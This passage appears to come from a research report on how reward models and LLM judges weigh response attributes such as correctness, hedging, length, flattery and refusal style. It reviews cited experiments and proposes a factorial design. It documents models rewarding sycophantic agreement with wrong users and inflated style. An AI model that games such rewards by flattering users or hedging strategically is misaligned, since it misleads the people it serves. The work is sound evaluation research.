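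All five models roughly matched how often people chose each attribute level, in all 13 experimental set-ups. The models' AMCEs usually agreed in sign with the human ones at a rate that met or came close to the researchers' threshold of 70 per cent. Their sizes were less accurate, and the typical error often exceeded 5 percentage points, the median AMCE in a set of highly cited conjoint studies. The models did worse still on effects within subgroups, and none reliably predicted individual choices. Switching from one model to another often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would.

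A model can therefore match people's average preferences for single attributes but combine those attributes differently. This could also be true of the customer "twins" in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, which are language models that imitate real people based on their past Reddit posts. The twins predicted those people's preferences with 87.73 per cent accuracy, but the paper's conjoint study used a fractional design and estimated only part-worths, so it did not measure interactions between attributes.

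These studies show that conjoint methods work when the chooser is a language model, but they don't show what a reward model rewards in a response. The models were shopping or playing a voter, and nobody used their choices as training rewards. The options were also easier to vary cleanly than the text of a response.

### Correctness and hedging

Fein and colleagues crossed correctness with hedging on five reward models. They took about 27,000 questions from four collections, covering school mathematics, exam subjects and general knowledge. The unhedged responses read "The answer is ...", and the hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they propose that a capable reward model should follow the order

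r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so hedging and correctness should ideally interact. The average effect of hedging can therefore be very misleading. The table compares three invented reward models. The last is the running example, limited to short answers without flattery.

| Invented reward model | C | C+U | I+U | I | Average effect of hedging | Interaction |
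|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ideal order | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Ignores hedging | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Running example | 3.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the first two models treat hedging identically. But training against the first, unlike the second, would encourage an assistant to hedge its wrong answers.

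The five real reward models didn't follow the ideal order. When the correct answer contained a hedge, it beat the wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The next table averages the published results over the four collections, giving each equal weight. The first column is the sum of the second column and the published drop.

| Reward model | C beats I | C+U beats I | I+U beats I | C+U beats C, if the model ranks C above I | C+U beats C, if it does not |
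|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 50% | 40% | 34% | 30% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% | 1% | 9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% | 5% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% | 2% | 6% |

These percentages put limits on the interaction between hedging and correctness. Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the hedged version of 13 per cent of wrong answers and between 3 and 9 per cent of correct ones, a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the difference is between 0 and 21 points in the same direction, and for the other three models the direction can't be determined from these figures.

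The interaction could be much larger in the scores than in the percentages. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of almost every answer, right or wrong. The percentages would be the same whether it deducted equal amounts for hedging in right and wrong answers or, as in the running example, far more in right ones.

The last two columns show a clearer pattern, with all five reward models preferring the hedged version of a correct answer more often when they had underrated that answer. The difference was largest for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a collection of questions with tempting wrong answers. It preferred the hedged version 15 per cent of the time when it ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and 77 per cent of the time when it didn't. This makes sense because a reward model can only base its treatment of hedges on its own estimate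 of whether an answer is right.

The hedge also adds seven words, so the average effect of hedging includes an effect of length. Length affects the interaction between hedging and correctness less. If seven extra words change the score by the same amount in right and wrong answers, that amount cancels when the researcher subtracts one hedging effect from the other.

In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence for correct answers and low confidence for wrong ones. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa.

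### Correctness and length

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The reward models compared both the short and long correct solutions with the same incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Change (points) |
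|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

Here length distorts the apparent effect of correctness. In a test where the correct solutions happened to be long, DeBERTa would score 83.7 per cent, the highest of the five models, even though it does no better than chance when the lengths are similar. The four newer models penalise long solutions, which Fein and colleagues attribute to efforts to remove the older preference for length from the training data.

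The experiment has no long incorrect solutions, so it can't show whether length and correctness interact. AllenAI-Llama-8B might deduct the same amount for length in every solution, or it might penalise length only in correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, may also have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions. A reward model that penalised those mistakes would appear to penalise length.

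Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven LLM judges with the opposite half of the design, expanding the wrong answer to about twice its length and leaving the correct one unchanged. A judge passed a pair only if it picked the correct answer both before and after the expansion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84.7 per cent of 245 difficult pairs, compared with 32.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, 20.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

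The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues chose only pairs that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong. The scores also don't separate length bias from general inaccuracy. GPT-4o mini was right on only about 27 per cent of these pairs overall, so it could not have passed many of them even with no length bias. And because only the wrong answers were lengthened, a judge biased against long answers would have found the expanded pairs easier, and the test would have counted that bias as robustness.

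Putting the two experiments together would not complete the design, because one tested reward models and the other LLM judges, on different questions. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, does include every combination. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine cells, which the benchmark groups by difficulty:

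| Style of the correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A gap between easy and hard accuracy shows that style affects the reward model's choices. The interaction between correctness and style appears as differences in accuracy among the three normal cells, where both responses have the same style. A model might choose correctly 90 per cent of the time between concise responses, 75 per cent between detailed ones and 60 per cent between formatted ones. Its normal accuracy, the average of the three, would be 75 per cent, the same as for a model that scored 75 per cent in every cell. Someone with the six underlying scores can measure the interaction better by subtracting the score gap between the correct and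 incorrect concise responses from the gap between the formatted ones.

However, the design has no concise responses with markdown, so it can't show whether formatting matters more in long answers. Also, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the formatted responses are the originals, and a language model rewrote them into the two plainer styles. Comparisons between the originals and the rewrites therefore have the same flaw as a single rewrite.

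### Agreement with right and wrong users

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding the user's answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to the prompt. They kept only the questions on which a reward model had scored the correct option highest before the user's answer was added. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then favoured the user's answer.

| Reward model | User is right | User is wrong | Average | Difference |
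|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2 | 63.3 | 61.8 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0 | 43.1 | 63.6 | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9 | 23.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6 | 58.3 | 79.0 | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3 | 30.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 |

Four of the five models favoured the user's answer at almost the same average rate, around 60 per cent. But DeBERTa favoured it about as often whether it was right or wrong, while Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured it four times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Reporting only the average would make the four models look equally sycophantic.

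Some of the agreement with wrong users may not be sycophancy. Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked the correct option first on every one of these questions, but when the user endorsed that option, the model ranked a different one first 10.7 per cent of the time. Sycophancy can't explain those changes. Any extra sentence in the prompt may change the ranking, and this instability probably accounts for some of the 30.8 per cent.

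The test also can't fully separate agreement from correctness, because an answer that agrees with the user is correct only when the user is right. To isolate agreement, a researcher would need to compare two wrong answers, only one of which the user had suggested.

### Refusal styles and the user's motive

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, crossed an attribute of the response with an attribute of the situation. They wrote neutral queries, such as a request for classic jokes, and gave each one a benign motive (compiling a coffee-table book) and a malicious one (finding jokes to offend people with). GPT-4o answered each query in five styles:

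- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and without openly refusing
- full compliance

In the study, 480 people took on the motives and rated 3,840 responses. Zheng and colleagues also scored the five styles with five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. The table compares people's satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the styles that most of these models favoured on the neutral queries. Each human average is the sum of the published regression coefficients for that cell.

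| Style | People, benign motive | People, malicious motive | Interaction | Preference models, benign motive | Preference models, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | (baseline) | favoured | |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | +0.31 | favoured | |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | +0.54 | | |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | +0.95 | | favoured |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | +0.99 | | favoured |

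Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points when the motive was benign and by about 3.0 when it was malicious. The average drop of 3.45 points obscures this difference. People seem to have minded a refusal less when the motive they were asked to imagine justified it. Partial compliance was the most popular alternative to full compliance under both motives.

Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about motive, that malicious users react worse to refusals than benign users do. They infer this from the coefficient of −0.61 on the interaction between direct refusal and motive, but the sign of that coefficient has no meaning because the regression includes a redundant variable. The variable records whether the response suited the motive, which the style and motive already determine because, in their design, a refusal always suits a malicious motive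 and full compliance always suits a benign one. Many sets of coefficients therefore fit the ratings equally well. The cell averages don't depend on which set the software reports, and they also reproduce the paper's simpler estimates, which leave motive out.

Motive affected the preference models far more strongly than it affected people. Most of the models ranked compliance above refusal under a benign motive and refusal above compliance under a malicious one. If the results were averaged over both motives, refusal would seem to have little effect on such a model's scores. Zheng and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them, so the size of the interaction is unknown. They also describe partial compliance as often the least favoured alternative to full compliance in every condition, which is hard to reconcile with how popular it was under benign motives.

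On a second set of queries that looked harmful, the models' rankings differed. QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

A reward model can differ from human ratings here without being at fault. Someone who wants jokes to hurt people with will be more satisfied if the assistant supplies them, but a developer may still want the reward model to prefer a refusal. The five styles also differ in length and information as well as tone. A direct refusal can be four words long, while full compliance is detailed and informative, so the experiment can't show how much of each preference is due to each of these differences.

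### The missing experiment

A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that independently randomised several attributes of a response and scored the results with a reward model. *JudgeProfile* (2026) covers 87 attributes, more than any of the experiments above, and 21 LLM judges. But it asks the judges which of two existing responses has more of each attribute. The researchers don't set the attributes, so the attributes remain confounded.

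A full experiment could use five attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Correctness | the right answer, or the same text with one name or number changed |
| Length | about 60 words, or about 180 words with the same facts |
| Hedging | a hedge, or a neutral phrase of equal length |
| Flattery | a compliment, or a neutral sentence of equal length |
| User's stated view | none, the right answer, the wrong answer used in the responses, or a different wrong answer |

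The first four attributes give sixteen versions of each response. The user's view is part of the prompt, so varying it requires no further responses. With 600 prompts, the researcher would need 9,600 responses. Scoring each one under four versions of its prompt would produce 38,400 scores per reward model.

Having the user suggest a second wrong answer separates agreement from correctness. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the wrong responses name Percy Shelley. The researcher measures the score gap between the wrong and right responses when the user suggests Percy Shelley, and again when the user suggests Lord Byron. Both times, the user is wrong and the right response disagrees with them. If the gap changes, the likely reason is that the wrong response agrees with the user only when the user suggests Percy Shelley. Comparing gaps also helps because different prompts may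 have different baseline scores.

The prompts should include 200 factual questions, 200 calculations and 200 requests for practical advice with a checkable answer, because earlier experiments found effects that changed direction between topics. If an interaction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the 95 per cent interval for its mean would be about ±0.08 points across all 600 prompts and ±0.14 points for each type. The prompts should not list answer options, because their order can affect accuracy. When Fein and colleagues listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24.3 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

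For each prompt, one language model should write all sixteen versions from the same list of facts, so that no version is an untouched original. The researcher should assign each prompt at random to one of three such models, and use several wordings of the hedge and the compliment.

Before scoring anything, the researcher should check that each version is correct or wrong as intended, and that the other attributes are balanced. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) illustrates why balance matters. In one of its sets of response pairs, the politer response was 29 per cent longer and contained 37 per cent more hedges. It also had an exclamation mark in 41 per cent of pairs, while the other response never did. A reward model's preference for the politer response could have come from any of these differences.

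The analysis would be a linear regression with a separate constant for each version of each prompt, all the interactions between pairs of attributes, and standard errors clustered by prompt. With all sixteen versions, the researcher could also test the three-way interactions that a half-size design has to assume are negligible. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of human ratings, lets the effect of a feature vary from one conversation to another. The same kind of model could let effects vary by prompt, and would estimate how far an average effect can be trusted for any particular prompt.

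A small, statistically insignificant interaction would not prove that two attributes are independent. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of people, uses a stricter standard. It calls a difference negligible only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within ±5 percentage points. Before seeing the scores, researchers could set the limit for a reward model at a tenth of the effect of correctness.

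For an LLM judge, the researcher could draw eight pairs per prompt at random from the sixteen versions and present each pair in both orders, which gives 9,600 verdicts with no user view stated. People could judge the same 4,800 pairs, which would show where their preferences differ from the model's.

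## Choice models fitted to existing comparisons

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can look for the same effects in existing comparisons. Public datasets contain many thousands of response pairs with a recorded winner. Nobody deliberately varied the attributes of these responses, but a researcher can label how the two responses in each pair differ and fit a choice model to the labels and winners.

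### From labels to weights

The researcher starts with a list of attributes. For each pair, a person or a language model decides which response has more of each one. The label d is +1 if response A has more, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Logistic regression then finds the weights w that make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ...)

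This model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum of part-worths in place of the score gap. If correctness has a weight of 2.0 and length a weight of 0.5, and A is longer but only B is correct, the model predicts that A wins with probability sigmoid(0.5 − 2.0), or 18 per cent. The weights describe the preferences of whoever made the choices, so weights fitted to annotators' choices describe what a reward model was trained to imitate, which may differ from what it learned.

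Without random assignment, the method depends on three further conditions. One is that the list includes every attribute that affects the choice and is correlated with a listed one. Otherwise the weight on the listed attribute includes part of the omitted one's effect, as in the naive estimates that Reber and colleagues compared with RATE's.

The attributes also must not be too strongly correlated, a problem statisticians call collinearity. If the labels for two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation, and the researcher needs about five times as many pairs to reach the same precision.

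Finally, the labels must be accurate. Suppose annotators always choose the correct answer and ignore length. Each pair has one correct response, which is also the longer one 75 per cent of the time. A language model labels which response is correct and gets 20 per cent of the pairs wrong at random. Annotators then choose the response labelled correct 92 per cent of the time when it is the longer one, but only 57 per cent of the time when it is the shorter one. The regression gives correctness a weight of 1.4 and length a weight of 1.1, because length helps to predict which labels are wrong. Length would also get a weight of 1.1 if the correctness label were left out, so controlling for correctness with this label does nothing to fix the estimate for length, and neither would collecting more pairs.

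### Agreement with the user in annotators' choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. Claude 2 suggested possible attributes, which the researchers grouped into 24, such as "truthful", "empathetic" and "well written". GPT-4 then labelled which response had more of each.

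The fitted model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in 1,000 held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72 per cent. The margin of error on the first figure is 2.8 points, so the two scores are indistinguishable.

No single attribute changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, although authoritativeness had a larger one in some checks. Truthfulness also helped a response win. The analysis probably understates all these effects, because it starts from a strong assumption that each weight is close to zero. For example, if an attribute differed in half the pairs and the response with more of it won 53 per cent of the time, the most probable estimate of that win rate, based on that attribute alone, would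 be 51.7 per cent.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the regression found the annotators' reasons. The list had no attribute for length, only related ones such as "concise and focused" and "rigorous", so the model may attribute some of length's effect to those. Sharma and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by removing attributes one at a time and refitting the model. The weights changed, but the overall pattern held. This shows the effect of omitting an attribute like those on the list, but omitting one that nobody thought of could have a larger effect.

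The agreement attribute is also broader than sycophancy. It combines two questions, one about views the user stated and one about views the user implied, because the data could not reliably separate their effects. Both questions cover preferences as well as beliefs. If a user asks for a cheap holiday and one response suggests a campsite, that response matches the user's preferences better, and most people would call it helpful.

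A more direct test in the same paper used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The plain corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the 95 per cent figure probably reflects a preference for developed arguments as well as for agreement.

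### Valid and invalid claims

The regression gives agreement a single weight, whether the user is right or wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these two cases in the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compare four answers written to reflect different values.

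A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each response's agreement with the claim from 0 to 6. The researchers then calculated a margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more minus the share in which it agreed less. A positive margin means that annotators tended to prefer agreement.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
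|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 regression, fits this description. In its two moral rows, which cover roughly the same subject, the margin is 11 points lower when the claim is invalid than when it is contested. The margin drops less in Community Alignment and rises by 4 points in Chatbot Arena. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers reported results for every group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group near that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

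These raw margins don't control for other attributes. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually come from different language models, so the more agreeable response may also be longer, better formatted or more accurate. A logit that interacts agreement with validity and controls for those attributes would be a better test. Even a correlation matters for training, though. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators may reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general.

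### Attributes discovered from the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derived the attributes from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They converted both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each input with a few recurring patterns, then found 32 common types of difference in each dataset, about four of which applied to any one pair. An LLM read five examples of each type and described it in words. The researchers kept a description only if a second LLM could use it to recognise the same difference in other pairs.

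A separate logistic regression for each remaining attribute controlled for the difference in word count. The table gives some of the effects on a response's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM (ratings by people in many countries) | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
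| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that annotators express in it. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the choices contain no information about how annotators feel about formality. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions but generated responses differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, so they differed mostly in content. Whoever generates the responses therefore sets the attribute levels, as the designer of a conjoint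 survey does, but usually without planning to.

In HH-RLHF, the description of the hedging attribute combines expressing uncertainty with failing to answer, so the 14-point penalty could be entirely for evasion. Because the researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, their results can't show whether annotators penalise a hedge less when the answer is wrong.

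Controlling only for length leaves out many other attributes. A response with headings may also be better organised or come from a stronger model, so the 19-point effect may partly reflect those differences. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their effects may not be causal, but note that a model can still learn from a correlation. When they relabelled the Chatbot Arena pairs in which annotators had preferred harmful content to a refusal, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37 per cent without loss of general performance. This is better evidence than the regression alone that the refusal pattern in the data affects what a model learns.

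### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

*JudgeProfile* applies the method to LLM judges on a much larger scale. Its 50,013 response pairs come from 17 public datasets. Each of the 21 judges chose an overall winner in every pair and decided, in separate calls, which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, and a label was used only if the judge picked the same response both times. The attribute questions took 182.7 million calls.

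The researchers wanted to know whether judges disagree because they see different attributes in the responses or because they weight the same attributes differently. They left two small models out of the main analysis because both chose the second response about 80 per cent of the time. Among the remaining judges, attribute labels agreed in 91.9 per cent of cases when two judges preferred the same response, and still agreed in 85.9 per cent when they preferred different ones. In one pair of responses about home workouts, eight judges preferred the first and eleven the second, but all nineteen found the second more specific.

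This agreement depends heavily on discarding inconsistent labels. When two judges chose different winners, both had a usable label in only 22 per cent of cases. With a single reading of each attribute and no filter, judges agreed on attributes 76.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 76.7 per cent for overall winners in the same pairs. The researchers asked for the overall winner in one order only, so the main comparison is between filtered attribute labels and unfiltered choices of winner.

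To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts, which predicted 82.2 per cent of them on average. The weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when fitted separately to two halves of the data. The average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94, so most of the difference between judges is real. Using the majority's labels for every judge hardly changed the result. With these shared labels, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

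Differences in weights are only part of the explanation, however. When the researchers replaced a judge's weights with another judge's, accuracy in predicting its verdicts fell from 82.2 to 79.9 per cent. Replacing its attribute labels instead lowered accuracy to 73.9 per cent. They warn that the two replacements are not equally large changes, so the larger drop doesn't prove that labels matter more.

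They also looked at pairs in which two judges had at least 20 usable labels in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time. Requiring 40 labels in common cut this to 7.5 per cent. Different weights on the attributes could explain the remaining disagreement, but so could attributes without a usable label, or the size of the differences between responses. A label records which response is longer, for example, but not by how much.

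### Labels that follow the verdict

A judge that likes a response may label it as more correct for that reason, which psychologists call a halo effect. The regression weight on correctness would then partly measure the judge's overall opinion, so the regression would be predicting the verdict partly from the verdict itself.

The published results from *JudgeProfile* allow a rough check on three of this report's attributes, and on sycophancy. The paper doesn't list flattery as a separate attribute, so judges may have counted it as sycophancy. These figures include all 21 judges.

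| Attribute | Labels agree, same winner | Labels agree, different winners | Both labels usable, different winners | Size of weight (average attribute = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% | 0.8 |
| Hedging | 89.4% | 89.4% | 18.0% | 0.6 |
| Sycophancy | 83.1% | 84.0% | 4.2% | 1.7 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% | 3.9 |

Two judges who pick different winners agree about verbosity almost as often as two who pick the same winner, but their agreement about correctness is 26 points lower. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would judges first deciding which answer was correct and then choosing it. The regression has the same equation and weights in both cases. Judges also tend to agree least on the attributes with the largest weights, which fits either explanation.

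Using other judges' labels should weaken a halo effect. When the researchers replaced each judge's own labels with the majority's, the average weight on harmfulness shrank from −5.7 to −2.5 and the weight on correctness from 4.3 to 3.3, both relative to the average attribute. But the weight on calibration, meaning how well a response's confidence matches its accuracy, rose from 1.9 to 3.3, so a halo effect can't be the only reason for these changes. The majority's labels may match a judge's own perceptions better on some attributes than on others.

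In the datasets' own labels, 84 of the 87 attributes were positively associated with winning, which is another sign of trouble. Winners tended to be rated both more verbose and more concise, and both more confident and more hedged. Each figure uses only the pairs with a usable label for that attribute, so these results don't strictly contradict each other. But they would also arise if judges tended to credit the better response with more of whatever attribute they were asked about.

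In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a Gemini model score 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini for sycophancy and untruthfulness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.40, which Keough treats as a pattern within one evaluator because the same judge produced both scores in a single call. The judge also gave 94 per cent of responses the best possible score for truthfulness, so that score varied little. It would be hard to distinguish a penalty for sycophancy from a penalty for falsehood in a regression that used these scores as separate attributes.

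In the same study, the judge agreed closely with a small human panel on whether a response had refused or complied, with a kappa of 0.78 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its sycophancy scores correlated only 0.23 with the panel's. The check covered 73 responses, most of them chosen because the judge had been inconsistent about them, and the panel consisted of Keough, three relatives and one other person. Even so, reporting only the kappa would give a misleading impression of how reliable the sycophancy labels are.

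A researcher could measure the halo effect directly by adding matched pairs of answers, identical except for a compliment, to the set that the judge labels. The two answers in each pair are equally correct, so if the judge labels the flattering one as more correct, the difference measures how much flattery affects its correctness labels.

### Effects that change between prompts and datasets

The prompt can be a confounder too. In Keough's study, Gemini models with no special instructions had an average sycophancy score of 3.27 out of 5 when users demanded praise and 1.72 when users asked for help with something unethical. If the models also wrote longer answers to users who wanted praise, length and sycophancy would be correlated across the whole dataset. That could happen even if, among answers to the same kind of prompt, the longer ones were less sycophantic.

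Instructions can create correlations in the same way. A third of the responses came from models told to put objective truth above agreement with the user. This instruction could reduce both sycophancy and errors, which would make the two scores correlate even if they were unrelated among models with the same instructions.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes this problem, because the prompt and usually the instructions are the same for both. But effects can still vary from prompt to prompt. *JudgeProfile* reports that the more verbose response was preferred 79 per cent of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, but only 27 per cent of the time in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K. Combining all 17 datasets gives 58.7 per cent, which suggests a mild preference for verbosity that neither of these two datasets shows.

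The way researchers select the pairs can also reverse an effect. In the pairs that *JudgeProfile* uses from *RM-Bench*, the correct response is always concise and the incorrect one is always detailed and formatted in markdown, so a regression could predict the correct response perfectly by choosing the shorter text. When the researchers fitted weights to these labels, several judges reached almost perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, but those pairs had the same flaw and could not reveal it. High accuracy on new pairs shows that the weights predict choices in data of the same kind, but they may fail on data where long answers are sometimes correct.

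### Text features and perceived attributes

Some researchers avoid LLM labels by measuring the text directly. Word counts have no halo effect, but a count of cautious phrases may not measure what readers mean by caution. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares the two approaches on 29,347 PRISM responses that 1,396 people rated from 1 to 100. Because the data are ratings, the analysis uses linear regression instead of a logit. It compares responses to the same prompt and controls for which language model wrote them.

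Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for similarity to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same model, the figure for length was only 1.8 points. Some of the 5.6 points may therefore come from other differences between models' responses, though the later comparisons also took place in a different setting.

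Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. The researchers tested whether people who cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more in their ratings. They measured each attribute in three ways:

- A *text proxy* is a single feature meant to match the attribute, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety.
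- A *composite* combines all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict readers' perceptions of the attribute.
- A *perceived profile* is the average rating that other participants gave the language model for that attribute.

With text proxies, the weight on an attribute rose by 0.08 points for each standard deviation of stated importance, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The rise was 0.42 points with composites and 0.93 with perceived profiles. Whether people's stated priorities appear to be related to what they reward therefore depends on which measure a researcher uses.

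The proxies mostly failed because they didn't measure what readers perceived. Cautious phrases were almost unrelated to perceived safety, as was the density of names and numbers to perceived factuality. Longer responses seemed more factual to readers, so in a regression on text features, the coefficient on length may include an effect of perceived factuality.

To guard against a halo effect, the researchers also drew the perceived profiles from a different half of the participants, so nobody's opinion of a response could influence its profile. When they paired each stated priority with the profile of the wrong attribute, the average effect was −0.06 points instead of 0.93. General quality alone therefore can't explain the result. But a profile describes a language model's usual responses, so it can't show whether one response is more factual than another from the same model.

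Researchers studying how a reward model scores hedging face the same choice. They can count phrases such as "I think", which is easy and consistent but misses answers that express doubt in other words. Or they can ask readers how confident each answer sounds, which would catch those answers, but readers may judge confidence partly by whether they believe the answer.

### Reward models built as weighted sums

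Developers can also build a reward model with explicit weights from the start. One component rates each attribute, and another adds up the ratings. ArmoRM, the reward model in many of the rewriting experiments, combines scores for separate objectives this way, with weights that depend on the context.

*JudgeProfile* shows that a simple version can work well. The researchers kept each judge's attribute labels and fitted 87 new weights to the preferences in each dataset. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. For four of the judges, the researchers compared this with fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself. The weighted sum did better on all four when only 256 labelled pairs per dataset were available. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better on three. For Qwen3.5-27B, the results with all the data were:

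| Method | Agreement with the datasets' preferences |
|---|---|
| Original judge | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum of 6 attributes | 73.3% |
| Weighted sum of 87 attributes | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 75.7% |

A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting, since a developer who sees an unwanted weight can change it. Weights fitted to preferences aren't necessarily the ones a developer would choose. Across the 17 datasets combined, the typical judge preferred the more sycophantic response 51.8 per cent of the time, so the data provide little basis for penalising sycophancy in a fitted model.

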